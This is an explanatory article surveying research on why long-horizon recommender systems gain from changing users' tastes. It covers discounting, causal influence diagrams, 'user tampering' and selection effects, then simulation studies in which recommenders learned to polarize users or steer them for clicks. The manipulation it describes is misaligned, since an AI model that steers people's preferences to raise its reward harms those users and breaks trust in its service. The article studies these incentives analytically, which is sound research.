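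This matters for the product that Ben would want after seeing it ten times. At first, showing it earns less than showing the familiar product. If the old recommender then goes back to the familiar product, Ben's extra interest never earns anything, so the software doesn't learn to start showing the other one. Repeated retraining could learn the full sequence by working backwards, but only if the logs included people who had already seen the product many times. The software can more easily learn that selling consoles leads to game sales, because the old recommender already sells games to people who own consoles.

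Kuaishou's Q-learning comes closest to planning a sequence of its own choices, because its target includes the value of the best action at the next meeting, but it can only raise or lower a creator's ranking score.

A discount factor above 0 doesn't guarantee much foresight either. In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pantea (2022) tested SlateQ and a version that learns a value for every whole page. Simulated users had 500 units of time, and each item took up to about 5. Better items gave back some of that time, which lengthened the session. With a discount factor of 0.5, both recommenders behaved myopically, favouring items that matched the user's current interests. The average quality of their recommendations was hardly better than with random choice.

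Pantea tried only that discount factor, but the way discounting shrinks distant rewards explains much of the result. The extra time comes at the end of a session, which is about 100 recommendations away for a new user. A reward that far off has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰ at γ = 0.5, 0.00003 at γ = 0.9, and 0.37 at γ = 0.99.

The same arithmetic applies to Meta's 15-day window, which Xu and colleagues equate with a discount factor of about 0.8 per day. A reward after three days counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward after a month doesn't count at all. When Facebook switched off its quality filters, the harm to activity took more than a month to appear, so a system with a two-week window would have learned to switch them off.

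Recent generative recommenders do not necessarily plan further ahead. Kuaishou's OneRec generates recommendations roughly as a language model generates text, with several tokens standing for each item, and its training includes reinforcement learning. But according to Matveev and colleagues, OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, learn to agree with an existing ranking model, which supplies the reward, and do not optimize long-term reward. A later version, OneRec-Think, uses reinforcement learning mainly to improve its reasoning about the user's next interaction.

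None of these deployed systems controls the whole user-item graph. Ie and colleagues model each user separately, while Li and colleagues model each viewer-creator pair separately. Li and colleagues' system can assign value to a viewer's growing attachment to one creator, but its model of that pair leaves out the creators the viewer stops watching as a result.

The companies leave out details that would help outsiders judge how far the systems look ahead. The YouTube homepage study omits the discount factor, the maximum number of days and the number of users, and it plots the gain in engagement without stating its size. Chen and colleagues say only that their reward reflects "different user activities", and do not give the number of users in their tests. Xu and colleagues report conversions but not Meta's revenue. Companies also choose which experiments to publish, so the successful tests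 are weak evidence of how often long-horizon training fails.

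## Why a long-horizon objective rewards changing users' tastes

Companies lengthen a recommender's horizon to capture effects such as return visits, but the longer sum of rewards also includes any clicks gained by changing what users like. Suppose a video site shows Ben one item per visit, from genre A or genre B. He clicks on A with probability 0.5, however often he sees it. He clicks on B with probability 0.2 at first, and that probability rises by 0.1 each time he sees a B item, up to 0.8. Every click earns a reward of 1.

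| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click on B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total clicks, only A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Total clicks, only B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

Over the first three visits, showing only B brings in 0.6 fewer clicks than showing only A. The totals are equal by the seventh visit, and B is ahead from the eighth. If a click on B brings in 1.5 times the margin of a click on A, B's total margin passes A's on the fourth visit. As with the shop's high-margin product, a myopic recommender would never start showing B.

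Discounting can reverse the result. Over ten visits with equal margins, B has the higher discounted total at a discount factor of 0.9 (3.43 to 3.26) but the lower one at 0.8 (2.05 to 2.23). The totals are equal at about 0.86.

If the visits have no fixed end, the condition is simple. Let *a* be the chance of a click on A, *b* the starting chance for B, δ the gain per showing, *n* the number of showings that produce a gain, and *m* B's margin relative to A's. Showing B pays when

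$$m\Bigl(b + \delta \sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^k\Bigr) > a.$$

With Ben's numbers and equal margins, this holds when γ is above about 0.805. As γ approaches 1, the left side approaches B's final click rate times its margin. When γ is close enough to 1, the recommender's choice therefore depends on where Ben's tastes end up and hardly at all on how long they take to get there.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* contains a more general theorem of this kind, about a user who has one of two sets of tastes and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best average without it, then causing the switch is optimal whenever the horizon is long enough.

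The sum counts each click according to Ben's tastes at the time he clicks. Ten showings of B would earn 2.0 clicks if he kept his initial tastes, and 8.0 if he had his final tastes from the start. A earns 5.0 either way, so B is the worse choice by his initial tastes and the better one by his final tastes. The reward doesn't depend on whether B is classical music or conspiracy theories, or on whether Ben would have agreed to the change.

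### The path through taste

A *causal influence diagram* shows where such an incentive can arise. Squares represent decisions, circles represent other variables, diamonds represent rewards, and arrows show what affects what. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) includes one for a recommender of news and social media posts.

At each step, a square represents the recommendation and a circle represents the record of what the user has seen and clicked. An arrow runs from the record to the recommendation because the recommender uses the record to choose. Arrows also run from both to the next record. A diamond represents the reward, which comes from comparing one record with the next.

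This diagram still leaves out the user's tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle at each step for the user's hidden tastes, with an arrow to the next record. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later tastes, because what people read can change what interests them.

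Two kinds of path now lead from a recommendation to a reward. The path that designers intend runs through the record alone:

$$\text{recommendation}_1 \to \text{record}_2 \to \text{reward}_1$$

Here the site shows Ben a video, he clicks on it, and the site gets its reward. The other path runs through his tastes:

$$\text{recommendation}_1 \to \text{taste}_2 \to \text{record}_3 \to \text{reward}_2$$

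The first video changes what Ben likes, which affects whether he clicks on the second video, and the next record includes that click.

An *instrumental control incentive* exists on a variable if the system can raise its reward by influencing that variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made this precise with a thought experiment. Keep the system's best decision in place, but give the variable *X* the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. There is an incentive on *X* if this changes the expected reward *U* under every optimal policy π*:

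$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

In Ben's case, we can treat the plan for all ten visits as one decision. Without discounting, the best plan is to show only B, which earns 5.9 clicks. If Ben saw the same videos but kept the tastes he would have had after seeing only A, the plan would earn 2.0 clicks. The other 3.9 clicks come through the change in his tastes, so the recommender has an incentive to control those tastes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the best plan is to show only A, which earns 2.23 discounted clicks however much Ben likes B. The recommender therefore no longer has that incentive, even though the diagram is the same.

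Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram *admits* this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a reward. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some numbers that fit the diagram, so a missing path rules the incentive out, but a path doesn't guarantee it. They acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

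Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can affect the user's tastes and doing so would raise its expected reward. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations did not affect later tastes. In the ten-visit example at γ = 0.9, a recommender that learned the best plan exploits user tampering because it would show B, but would have learned to show A if tastes were fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a Q-learning recommender that exploited user tampering with simulated users.

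The second definition doesn't require guessing at a recommender's intentions, but it is broader than the word "tampering" suggests. It includes a recommender that learns to vary its suggestions because people get bored, since that recommender behaves differently from one trained in a world without boredom. It might also include a myopic recommender that shows B a few times by chance and then keeps showing it because Ben now clicks on it.

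### Changing the user without changing the scoring rule

Researchers had already studied a similar-looking problem called *reward-function tampering*, in which a system changes the rule that determines its reward, for example by getting the software to count each click as 100. A recommender that changes Ben's tastes doesn't change this rule. Each click is still worth 1, but Ben clicks more often. His tastes affect how he responds to a recommendation, so they belong to the transition part of the decision process. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore classify user tampering as tampering with transitions.

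The distinction matters because the known remedies for reward-function tampering protect the designers' intended scoring rule, and they rely on that rule staying fixed whatever the system does. But Ben's tastes change, both with what he sees and for reasons of his own, so recommendation has no fixed rule to protect.

Three of the remedies also require *uninformativity*, meaning the hidden quantity must not affect the next state the system observes. For a recommender, this would mean deleting the arrow from Ben's tastes to the record of his clicks. The recommender then couldn't learn anything about what he likes from his clicks.

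A fourth remedy does not need that assumption. Everitt and colleagues propose training a separate model of the user's original tastes and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. Ten showings of B would then earn 2.0 and ten showings of A would earn 5.0, so changing Ben's tastes would gain nothing. But the model has to predict what the original Ben would click. If its training data come from people who have already watched a lot of B, its predictions will reflect their changed tastes. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. Later work on path-specific objectives develops the same idea.

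Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that this is a quick fix. Learning such a detailed model of each user is hard, and the model goes out of date. If Ben develops an interest in politics on his own, a recommender that relies on his old tastes will keep showing him very little political content. Updating the model would solve that problem only if the site could tell changes it caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

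### Selection among myopic models

A company can also reward steering without giving any model a long horizon. Suppose the video site trains two myopic recommenders on separate groups of users like Ben, and by chance one group gets mostly A and the other mostly B. The model that shows A gets more clicks on the first visit, but if the site compares click rates on the fifth visit or later, it will pick the model that shows B and copy it to everyone. The site has then selected a model for its later results, even though neither model estimated any future reward. Because the site compared only current click rates, it ignored the clicks that model lost on earlier visits.

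Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that a learning system causes in its own future data, including a change in users' tastes or in who the users are. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. With a myopic recommender, the incentive to show Ben genre B is present but normally hidden.

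Their experiments used *population-based training*, which trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Training each model is the inner loop, and selecting among models is the outer loop.

In the first test, a model had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, so it doesn't benefit a model whose objective covers only that round.

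The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a model played against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward in the current round, so a model with a discount factor of 0 should defect. But cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward, so a model that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is like showing Ben genre B, because both lower the immediate reward and raise later rewards.

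Models trained with standard methods almost never learned the behaviour with the delayed payoff without the outer loop, but they often did with population-based training and large populations. Larger populations and more frequent selection made this more likely. When Krueger and colleagues instead used the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE in the outer loop, models also learned the behaviour, but only if the outer loop added up rewards over more than one step.

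Even without an outer loop, myopic Q-learning (γ = 0) ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last move, so its record of cooperating came mostly from rounds after it had cooperated, where the reward was 0, and its record of defecting came mostly from rounds after it had defected, where the reward was −0.5. It therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one. This result depended on a special starting point, and with ordinary initialization the algorithm always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

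The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network used supervised learning to predict which article each user would click on, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top. Whenever a user saw an article at the top, that user type became more interested in its topic. User types that liked what they saw at the top also visited more often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using 20 networks in each trial and selecting for accuracy.

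Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also shifted users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of visitors faster. After a few hundred steps, a single user type usually accounted for almost all visits. Part of the gain in accuracy can therefore come from losing people who are hard to predict, without changing anyone's tastes.

The simulation had taste shift built in, so it provides no evidence about how easily real people change. It shows that selection can increase the shift when the prediction task and the measure of success stay the same. At equal accuracy, selection was associated with more shift only above 60% accuracy, and with less below that. The result also required a fairly even mix of users at the start, and visiting habits that changed faster than interests.

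Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the models among copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of each model's actions went to a different model. This *context swapping* brought the behaviour close to its normal level in the two small tests but did not noticeably reduce the shift on the simulated news site.

Ordinary product development also has an outer loop, in which companies run A/B tests and keep the version that does best. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) includes such tests among the ways a firm can optimize for the behaviour its own system causes. The length of the test acts as a horizon. A test of one or two weeks, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as typical, can favour only taste shifts that improve the measured results within that time.

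### Making people predictable

In the best-known version of the argument, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) argued in *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee that social media recommenders maximize clicks or engagement by gradually changing users' behaviour until it is easier to predict what they will consume. He added that people with more extreme views and tastes are probably more predictable, so polarization could result even if the algorithm has no political leaning. In a later Senate statement, Russell described the users changed this way as "more predictable consumers of content".

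Research on *performative prediction*, which studies predictions that change what they predict, supports part of this argument. *Performative Prediction* (2023) separates two ways of predicting well. One is to learn how people behave now, and the other is to steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If φ is the current model, θ is a new one and *D* is the data that people produce under a given model, the new model's error after deployment is

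$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{error on current behaviour}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{effect of steering}}.$$

Suppose that Ben currently clicks on half of the items in some genre. The best constant prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. A new model predicts 0.9 and, once deployed, leads him to click 90% of the time. Its error on the old data is 0.41, so it would lose to the current model in a test on that data. After deployment its error is only 0.09, so it would win a live test. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly shows that a perfectly calibrated predictor can be far from the one with the lowest error, because minimising error may require steering the data.

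But most recommenders' reward comes from clicks or sales, not predictability. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but brings the site no reward. In the example of genres A and B, Ben's chance of clicking on B rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The site gains because he clicks more, even though his response to B is exactly as uncertain at the end as at the start.

Predictability is more valuable when the right item is hard to find. Suppose Cleo wants to watch one of ten topics each day, chosen at random, and clicks with probability 0.8 if the site shows it. With one item on the screen, the site gets 0.08 clicks a day on average. If it could give her a lasting interest in a single topic, it would get 0.8. Rewarding clicks would then strongly favor policies that make her more predictable. Whether people with extreme political views are more predictable in this way is an empirical question,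 which Russell answers by appealing to common sense.

Russell also testified, on the basis of theory and simulations, that recommenders already manipulate users this way. He acknowledged that researchers cannot run large experiments to test this because the companies do not give them access. The theory does support the claim that a capable recommender with a long enough horizon would steer users if their tastes were easy enough to change. But most of the deployed systems described earlier plan over hours or days, and several use ordinary prediction, so they may not meet these conditions.

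### When the incentive is weak or absent

If all items earn the same margin, the site gains nothing by changing Ben's tastes when it already has something he likes as much as he could ever come to like B. For example, if he clicked on A with probability 0.8, showing him B would not be worthwhile at any discount factor. Better matching therefore weakens the incentive to steer, although a higher margin on B can restore it.

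A system has less reason to change users' tastes when those tastes barely move. If each showing raised Ben's interest in B by 0.01 instead of 0.1, B would overtake A on the 62nd visit instead of the eighth. With no fixed end to the visits, γ would have to exceed about 0.974 for steering him toward B to be worthwhile. Hardt and colleagues prove a related bound for systems that aim to predict accurately. They define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it can cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. The most the firm can gain by steering people, compared with learning from current data, is proportional to this power, so a firm with little of it loses little by taking people's behaviour as given.

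When margins are equal, a recommender whose objective covers fewer than eight visits has no reason to show Ben genre B. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that a system cannot carry out a type of influence during training if that influence takes more steps than the training horizon allows. The paper also attributes a myopic recommender's clickbait to an incentive to influence users, because its definition covers any objective for which all optimal policies change users compared with doing nothing. The causal-diagram definition excludes this clickbait because the recommender gets its click before the user loses trust, so the reward does not depend on that loss.

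If Ben might leave after any visit, regardless of what he has seen, the risk works like extra discounting. At γ = 0.95, B stops being worthwhile when his chance of leaving exceeds about 15% per visit. The result is different if he leaves because he is disappointed. Suppose there is no discounting, and Ben has a 10% chance of leaving for good each time he ignores a recommendation. Showing only A then earns 10 clicks on average before he leaves, and showing only B earns about 31. The early losses are larger than before, but if he stays long enough to like B, he is rarely disappointed again. The two plans earn about the same only when that chance of leaving is 50%. A moderate risk of losing dissatisfied users can therefore strengthen the incentive to change what they like.

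Competing services protect people more if they use them before their tastes have changed. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, where people adjust their data to get better treatment from an algorithm, two firms with perfectly interchangeable services can have no performative power. A single firm has the most power when it can personalize its decisions. The model does not include changes in taste, so it applies to viewers only by analogy. People may also resist without switching services. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, users who limit the drift by clicking less eventually stop clicking altogether and lose whatever they enjoyed on the platform. A recommender that anticipated this response would have less reason to shift their opinions.

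A recommender can't exploit an effect it can't detect. Suppose the site compares users who have seen B once with users who haven't. To detect a rise in the click rate from 20% to 30% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 300 people in each group. To detect a rise from 20% to 20.1%, it needs about 2.5 million per group. Only large platforms have that many users. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) also prove a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. If a recommender shifts tastes quickly, its earlier data describe its current users less accurately.

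If the old recommender's logs never include the later gains, as in the earlier shop example, a new recommender may not learn to steer users' tastes even when its effect on them is detectable. The objective still rewards steering, and a change in the training method or data could reveal that incentive.

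## Simulated recommenders that learned to steer

In a simulation, a recommender can try any sequence of recommendations without harming anyone, and researchers can read the simulated users' tastes directly. But they must first write rules for how those tastes change, or take them from a model trained on old data. The results depend on these rules as much as on the learning algorithm.

### Profiling, polarizing and satisfying

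Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a site that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A user's tastes are the probabilities of clicking on a post from each source. The five kinds of user start as follows:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
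| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Users' tastes change by a single rule. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 0.75. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users who see left-wing posts. The centrist's tastes never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from an experiment by Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

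The recommender can't observe these probabilities, only how many posts from each source the user has seen and clicked. Each click earns a reward of 1, and with a discount factor of 0.999 the last click counts 97% as much as the first. Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning without a neural network because it provably converges to the best policy. A deep network might have learned a harmless policy only because it failed to find one with a higher reward.

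They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each kind of user. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, while centrist users got posts that matched their initial tastes.

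The middle phase is hard to explain except as steering. By then the recommender has good evidence of the user's leanings, yet it shows strong-left users right-wing posts, each of which gives up at least 0.3 expected clicks. The centrist serves as a rough control, since the middle phase disappeared for this user, whose tastes it could not change. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of user not seen in training, and retraining produced much the same policy each time.

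The rules of the simulation made this outcome very likely. If the growth factor is always 1.1, seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones get 17.95 clicks from a strong-left user, while 30 left-wing posts get 12. Even a single right-wing post at the start increases total clicks if the factor exceeds about 1.026. With 30 recommendations and almost no discounting, steering gets more clicks unless the growth factor is very close to 1.

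A much simpler policy earned a similar reward. It showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that Q-learning kept converging on the polarizing policy although a less manipulative one did about as well. But the simple policy also polarizes users. Its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, and it then benefits from the change they cause. A cleaner comparison, taken from their own definition of user tampering, would be with the same recommender trained on users whose tastes never change.

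### Choosing whom people meet

In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) took the method that Meirom and colleagues used to contain epidemics and adapted it to a recommender that proposes new contacts.

The simulated people play a prisoner's dilemma with each of their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each person either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects against all of them. Their payoff *f* is the total from all these games.

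At each step, the simulation picks a person A and one of A's neighbours, B. About half the time, A considers copying B's strategy and does so with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

The larger β is, the more payoffs matter. In the network of 500 people, β is 0.005 and people have 30 neighbours on average. A cooperator with 15 cooperating and 15 defecting neighbours gets a payoff of 0, while a defector in the same position gets 30. The cooperator would copy the defector with probability 0.54, so defection spreads slowly.

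The rest of the time, people can change their contacts. They want to keep neighbours who cooperate and replace those who defect, and the person with the higher payoff is more likely to get their way. The recommender picks the new neighbour from the whole network, and the person always accepts. The recommender can't change anyone's strategy directly, but it influences whom they might copy.

Carvalho compared two rewards. One is the number of rewiring requests that people make during a run, which stands for engagement. The other is the final share of cooperators, which stands for the good of society, and Carvalho calls a recommender trained on it "aligned". The master's thesis behind the paper, which Carvalho (2021) wrote under the same title, contains the full results. This table gives the best policy that training produced for each reward, averaged over 1,000 runs:

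| People | Trained for cooperation: final cooperators | Requests | Trained for requests: final cooperators | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 27 | 15% | 50 |
| 30 | 74% | 482 | 51% | 577 |
| 100 | 89% | 1,971 | 3% | 5,050 |
| 500 | 68% | 7,901 | No result given | No result given |

The recommender trained to maximize requests left few cooperators in the networks of 10 and 100 people, but about half in the network of 30. There, 90% of the people it recommended were cooperators, because a run ends as soon as everybody has the same strategy. Recommending random defectors brings in more requests per step (0.64 compared with 0.38), but everyone is soon defecting, and the run ends after about 470 steps with 300 requests. The trained recommender kept the average run going for 1,510 steps. Carvalho explains in the thesis that a recommender maximizes requests by preventing the population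 from settling on one strategy, which does not always mean promoting defectors.

This exception arises partly because the simulation stops when its users become alike, which a real platform wouldn't do. If the simulation kept running, a population of defectors would keep asking for new neighbours forever, and recommending defectors would probably be the best way to collect requests.

Training also scaled badly. The policy trained to get requests in the network of 100 people received 3,331 there, fewer than the 4,118 from recommending people at random. The 5,050 in the table came from a policy trained on ten people. A policy trained on 30 people got 1,859 requests in the network of 100, the fewest of any policy tested there, and left 89% of people cooperating. The more elaborate of Carvalho's two network designs, which takes each person's neighbours into account, never converged with 100 or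 500 people. The policy that worked best for 500 people was trained on a network of 100.

Carvalho suspects that requests are harder to learn from because the recommender receives their count only at the end of a run and has no input that tracks it, whereas its input includes the share of cooperators throughout. In the network of 100, training failed to find an existing strategy that earned a higher reward.

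Rewiring requests are also a doubtful measure of engagement. People make them only when they are stuck with a defector, so the reward measures dissatisfaction, and a fully cooperative population makes none. The conflict between engagement and cooperation therefore follows partly from how engagement is defined. A dating service that loses its customers once they find a partner has a similar problem, but people who like what a video site shows them tend to use it more. Carvalho also presents the experiment as a test of user retention, although no user could leave.

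### Competition between recommenders

In a further experiment with 1,000 people, Carvalho let users switch recommenders. Each recommender can suggest only its own users as contacts. From time to time, a person compares payoffs with a neighbour and may copy the neighbour's recommender, using the same formula as for copying strategies.

Carvalho lacked the computing power to train policies on a network this large, so used hand-written rules instead. The "aligned" rule recommends a random cooperator. The "engagement" rule recommends anybody at random, because that drew the most requests. Under the "local" rule, people have no recommender and choose one of the defector's other neighbours as a new contact.

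| Starting mix | Final cooperators | Requests per 1,000 steps | Final share of the starting majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All engagement | 0.06 | 716 | |
| All local | 0.00 | 635 | |
| All aligned | 0.52 | 345 | |
| 90% local, 10% engagement | 0.00 | 658 | 93% |
| 90% local, 10% aligned | 0.36 | 414 | 43% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | 0.47 | 422 | 44% |
| 90% local, 10% a mix of rules | 0.43 | 405 | 23% |

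Carvalho's run with an aligned minority and an engagement majority had 41% fewer requests per step than the run with the engagement rule alone. Carvalho reports total requests, which were nearly six times as high in the mixed run (417,636) because it lasted about ten times as long. The higher total therefore doesn't show that competition increased requests.

The aligned rule spread from 10% of users to more than half, whether most users started with the engagement rule or the local one. The engagement rule lost users to the local rule. Carvalho concludes that competition generally leaves the simulated society better off and may protect people from misaligned recommenders.

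That conclusion depends heavily on the hand-written rules. The "engagement maximizer" is a random recommender, and it left slightly more cooperators than no recommender did. Its failure to spread is weak evidence of how a recommender trained to win users would do. Carvalho expects that training under competition could produce a "bait-and-switch", in which a recommender serves people well until most of them use it and then exploits them, but did not test this.

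The simulated users can also see how well their neighbours are doing and switch recommenders without losing anything. On a real social network, somebody who leaves may lose touch with friends who stay, and it's hard to tell whether a friend is happier because of a different recommender.

### Understanding users or changing them

A new recommender can get more clicks by finding what people already like or by getting them to click on other things. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulation framework for distinguishing the two. Before any recommendations, the framework shows each simulated user every item separately and records the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities are the user's initial favourites. The researchers then train a recommender, let it interact with the same users, and measure the click rate and the share of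 clicks that go to those favourites.

In their definition, a recommender manipulates users if the users' preferences change during the interaction and the change increases clicks or revenue. Intent is irrelevant, so the definition covers profitable taste shifts caused by a myopic recommender as well as steering. It also covers effects within a single page, which may not change users' lasting tastes.

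One such effect is the decoy. In the first of four experiments, a traveller chooses between ways to travel, each with a time and a price. The probability of choosing an option depends on how much worse it is than the alternatives on each measure. A traveller who looks at a fast, expensive option (time 0.1, price 0.8) and a slow, cheap one (0.8, 0.2) takes the fast one 39% of the time and the slow one 35%. Adding a third option that is slower and more expensive than the slow one (1.0, 0.4) makes the slow one look good by comparison. The traveller then takes the slow one 33% of the time and the fast one 24%, and the chance of booking anything rises from 74% to 76%.

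Zhu and colleagues trained two ranking models, neither of which planned ahead, on data from a strategy that deliberately placed decoys at the top of the page. The model that considers the whole page learned more of this pattern than the one that scores each item separately. It got more clicks, and fewer of them went to the traveller's favourite.

The second experiment replaced the hand-written traveller with a neural network trained to imitate people's clicks on search results. Ranking items by initial preference produced a click rate of 19.6%, with 84% of clicks on favourites. Choosing the order that maximized clicks raised the click rate to 23.2% and lowered the share on favourites to 55%. The trained models stayed much closer to the first ranking. The whole-page model had a click rate of 20.3%, with 73% of clicks on favourites, and the item-by-item model had a click rate of 20.1%, with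 75% on favourites. This experiment therefore provides only weak evidence of manipulation by ordinary algorithms.

The other two experiments followed users over several rounds. In one, the simulated users followed hand-written rules. They had interests in ten topics and a limited amount of time, and better documents used up that time more slowly. In the other, a neural network trained on logs from NetEase Games simulated the users. Taste shift is 0 if a user's ranked list of favourites stays the same and 1 if the old and new lists have nothing in common.

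| Simulation | Recommender | Click rate | Clicks on initial favourites | Taste shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Follows initial tastes | 36.3% | 67% | 0.002 |
| Topics | Click predictor without recent clicks | 37.3% | 53% | 0.007 |
| Topics | Click predictor with recent clicks | 38.3% | 32% | 0.014 |
| Topics | Planner | 38.6% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Games | Follows initial tastes | 43.8% | 100% | 0.650 |
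| Games | Click predictor without recent clicks | 45.7% | 69% | 0.756 |
| Games | Click predictor with recent clicks | 49.5% | 61% | 0.769 |
| Games | Reinforcement learning | 55.2% | 57% | 0.774 |

The planner in the topic simulation chose documents for their expected clicks over all remaining rounds. For the first nine of 20 rounds, it got fewer clicks than the recommender that followed users' initial tastes. After that it got more, because its users stayed longer.

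The predictors learned only to estimate the next click. But in the topic simulation, half of their training data came from the planner. The predictor with access to recent clicks achieved 85% of the planner's gain in clicks and 65% of its extra taste shift. In the game simulation, where all the training data came from the reinforcement learner, predictors also moved towards its behaviour. A company that replaces a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one may therefore keep some of the steering if it trains the new one on the old one's logs.

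It is less clear that users were worse off. The planner in the topic simulation moved people towards topics with better documents because these documents kept them on the platform. Zhu and colleagues' definition of manipulation would include a site that gets its readers interested in better journalism and earns more clicks as a result.

In the game simulation, even the recommender that followed initial tastes caused a shift of 0.650, and reinforcement learning added only 0.124 to that. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated in this way, but their simulated users were a network that predicts clicks from past clicks. If somebody in the logs clicks on a strategy game and later on another, the first click may have created the interest or merely revealed it. The network makes the same prediction in both cases, and the simulation treats every change in its predictions as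 a change in taste.

### An operator with a political aim

In the experiments above, the recommenders steered users, if at all, only to get clicks or requests. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, asked what would happen if a platform's operator wanted to change people's politics and wrote that aim into the reward.

Each simulated user has a political position *b* between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each post has a position *c*. Seeing a post moves the user by an amount proportional to

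$$d\,(1-d^2), \qquad \text{where } d = c - b.$$

A post less than 1 away from the user pulls the user towards it, and a post more than 1 away pushes the user in the opposite direction. For a user at −0.2, a post at 0.3 gives a value of 0.375, which moves the user right, while a post at 1.0 gives −0.528, which moves the user left. The effect grows with each click, so new users barely move, and it shrinks as users approach the extremes. Users click most on posts close to their position and may leave if they find too little to click on.

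Sparr trained three deep Q-learning recommenders that had access to the last 100 recommendations and clicks but not to users' positions. The ordinary one earned a reward for every click. The polarizing one earned it only for clicks on far-left or far-right posts, and the depolarizing one only for clicks on posts in the middle three of the seven categories. All three lost a point if the user left. Sparr then tested them on the same 1,000 users for up to 500 recommendations each, along with a random recommender and a simple rule that tries different posts and then sticks with the category that gets the most clicks.

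| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule | 61% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 60% | 15% |
| Polarizing | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarizing | 51% | 23% |

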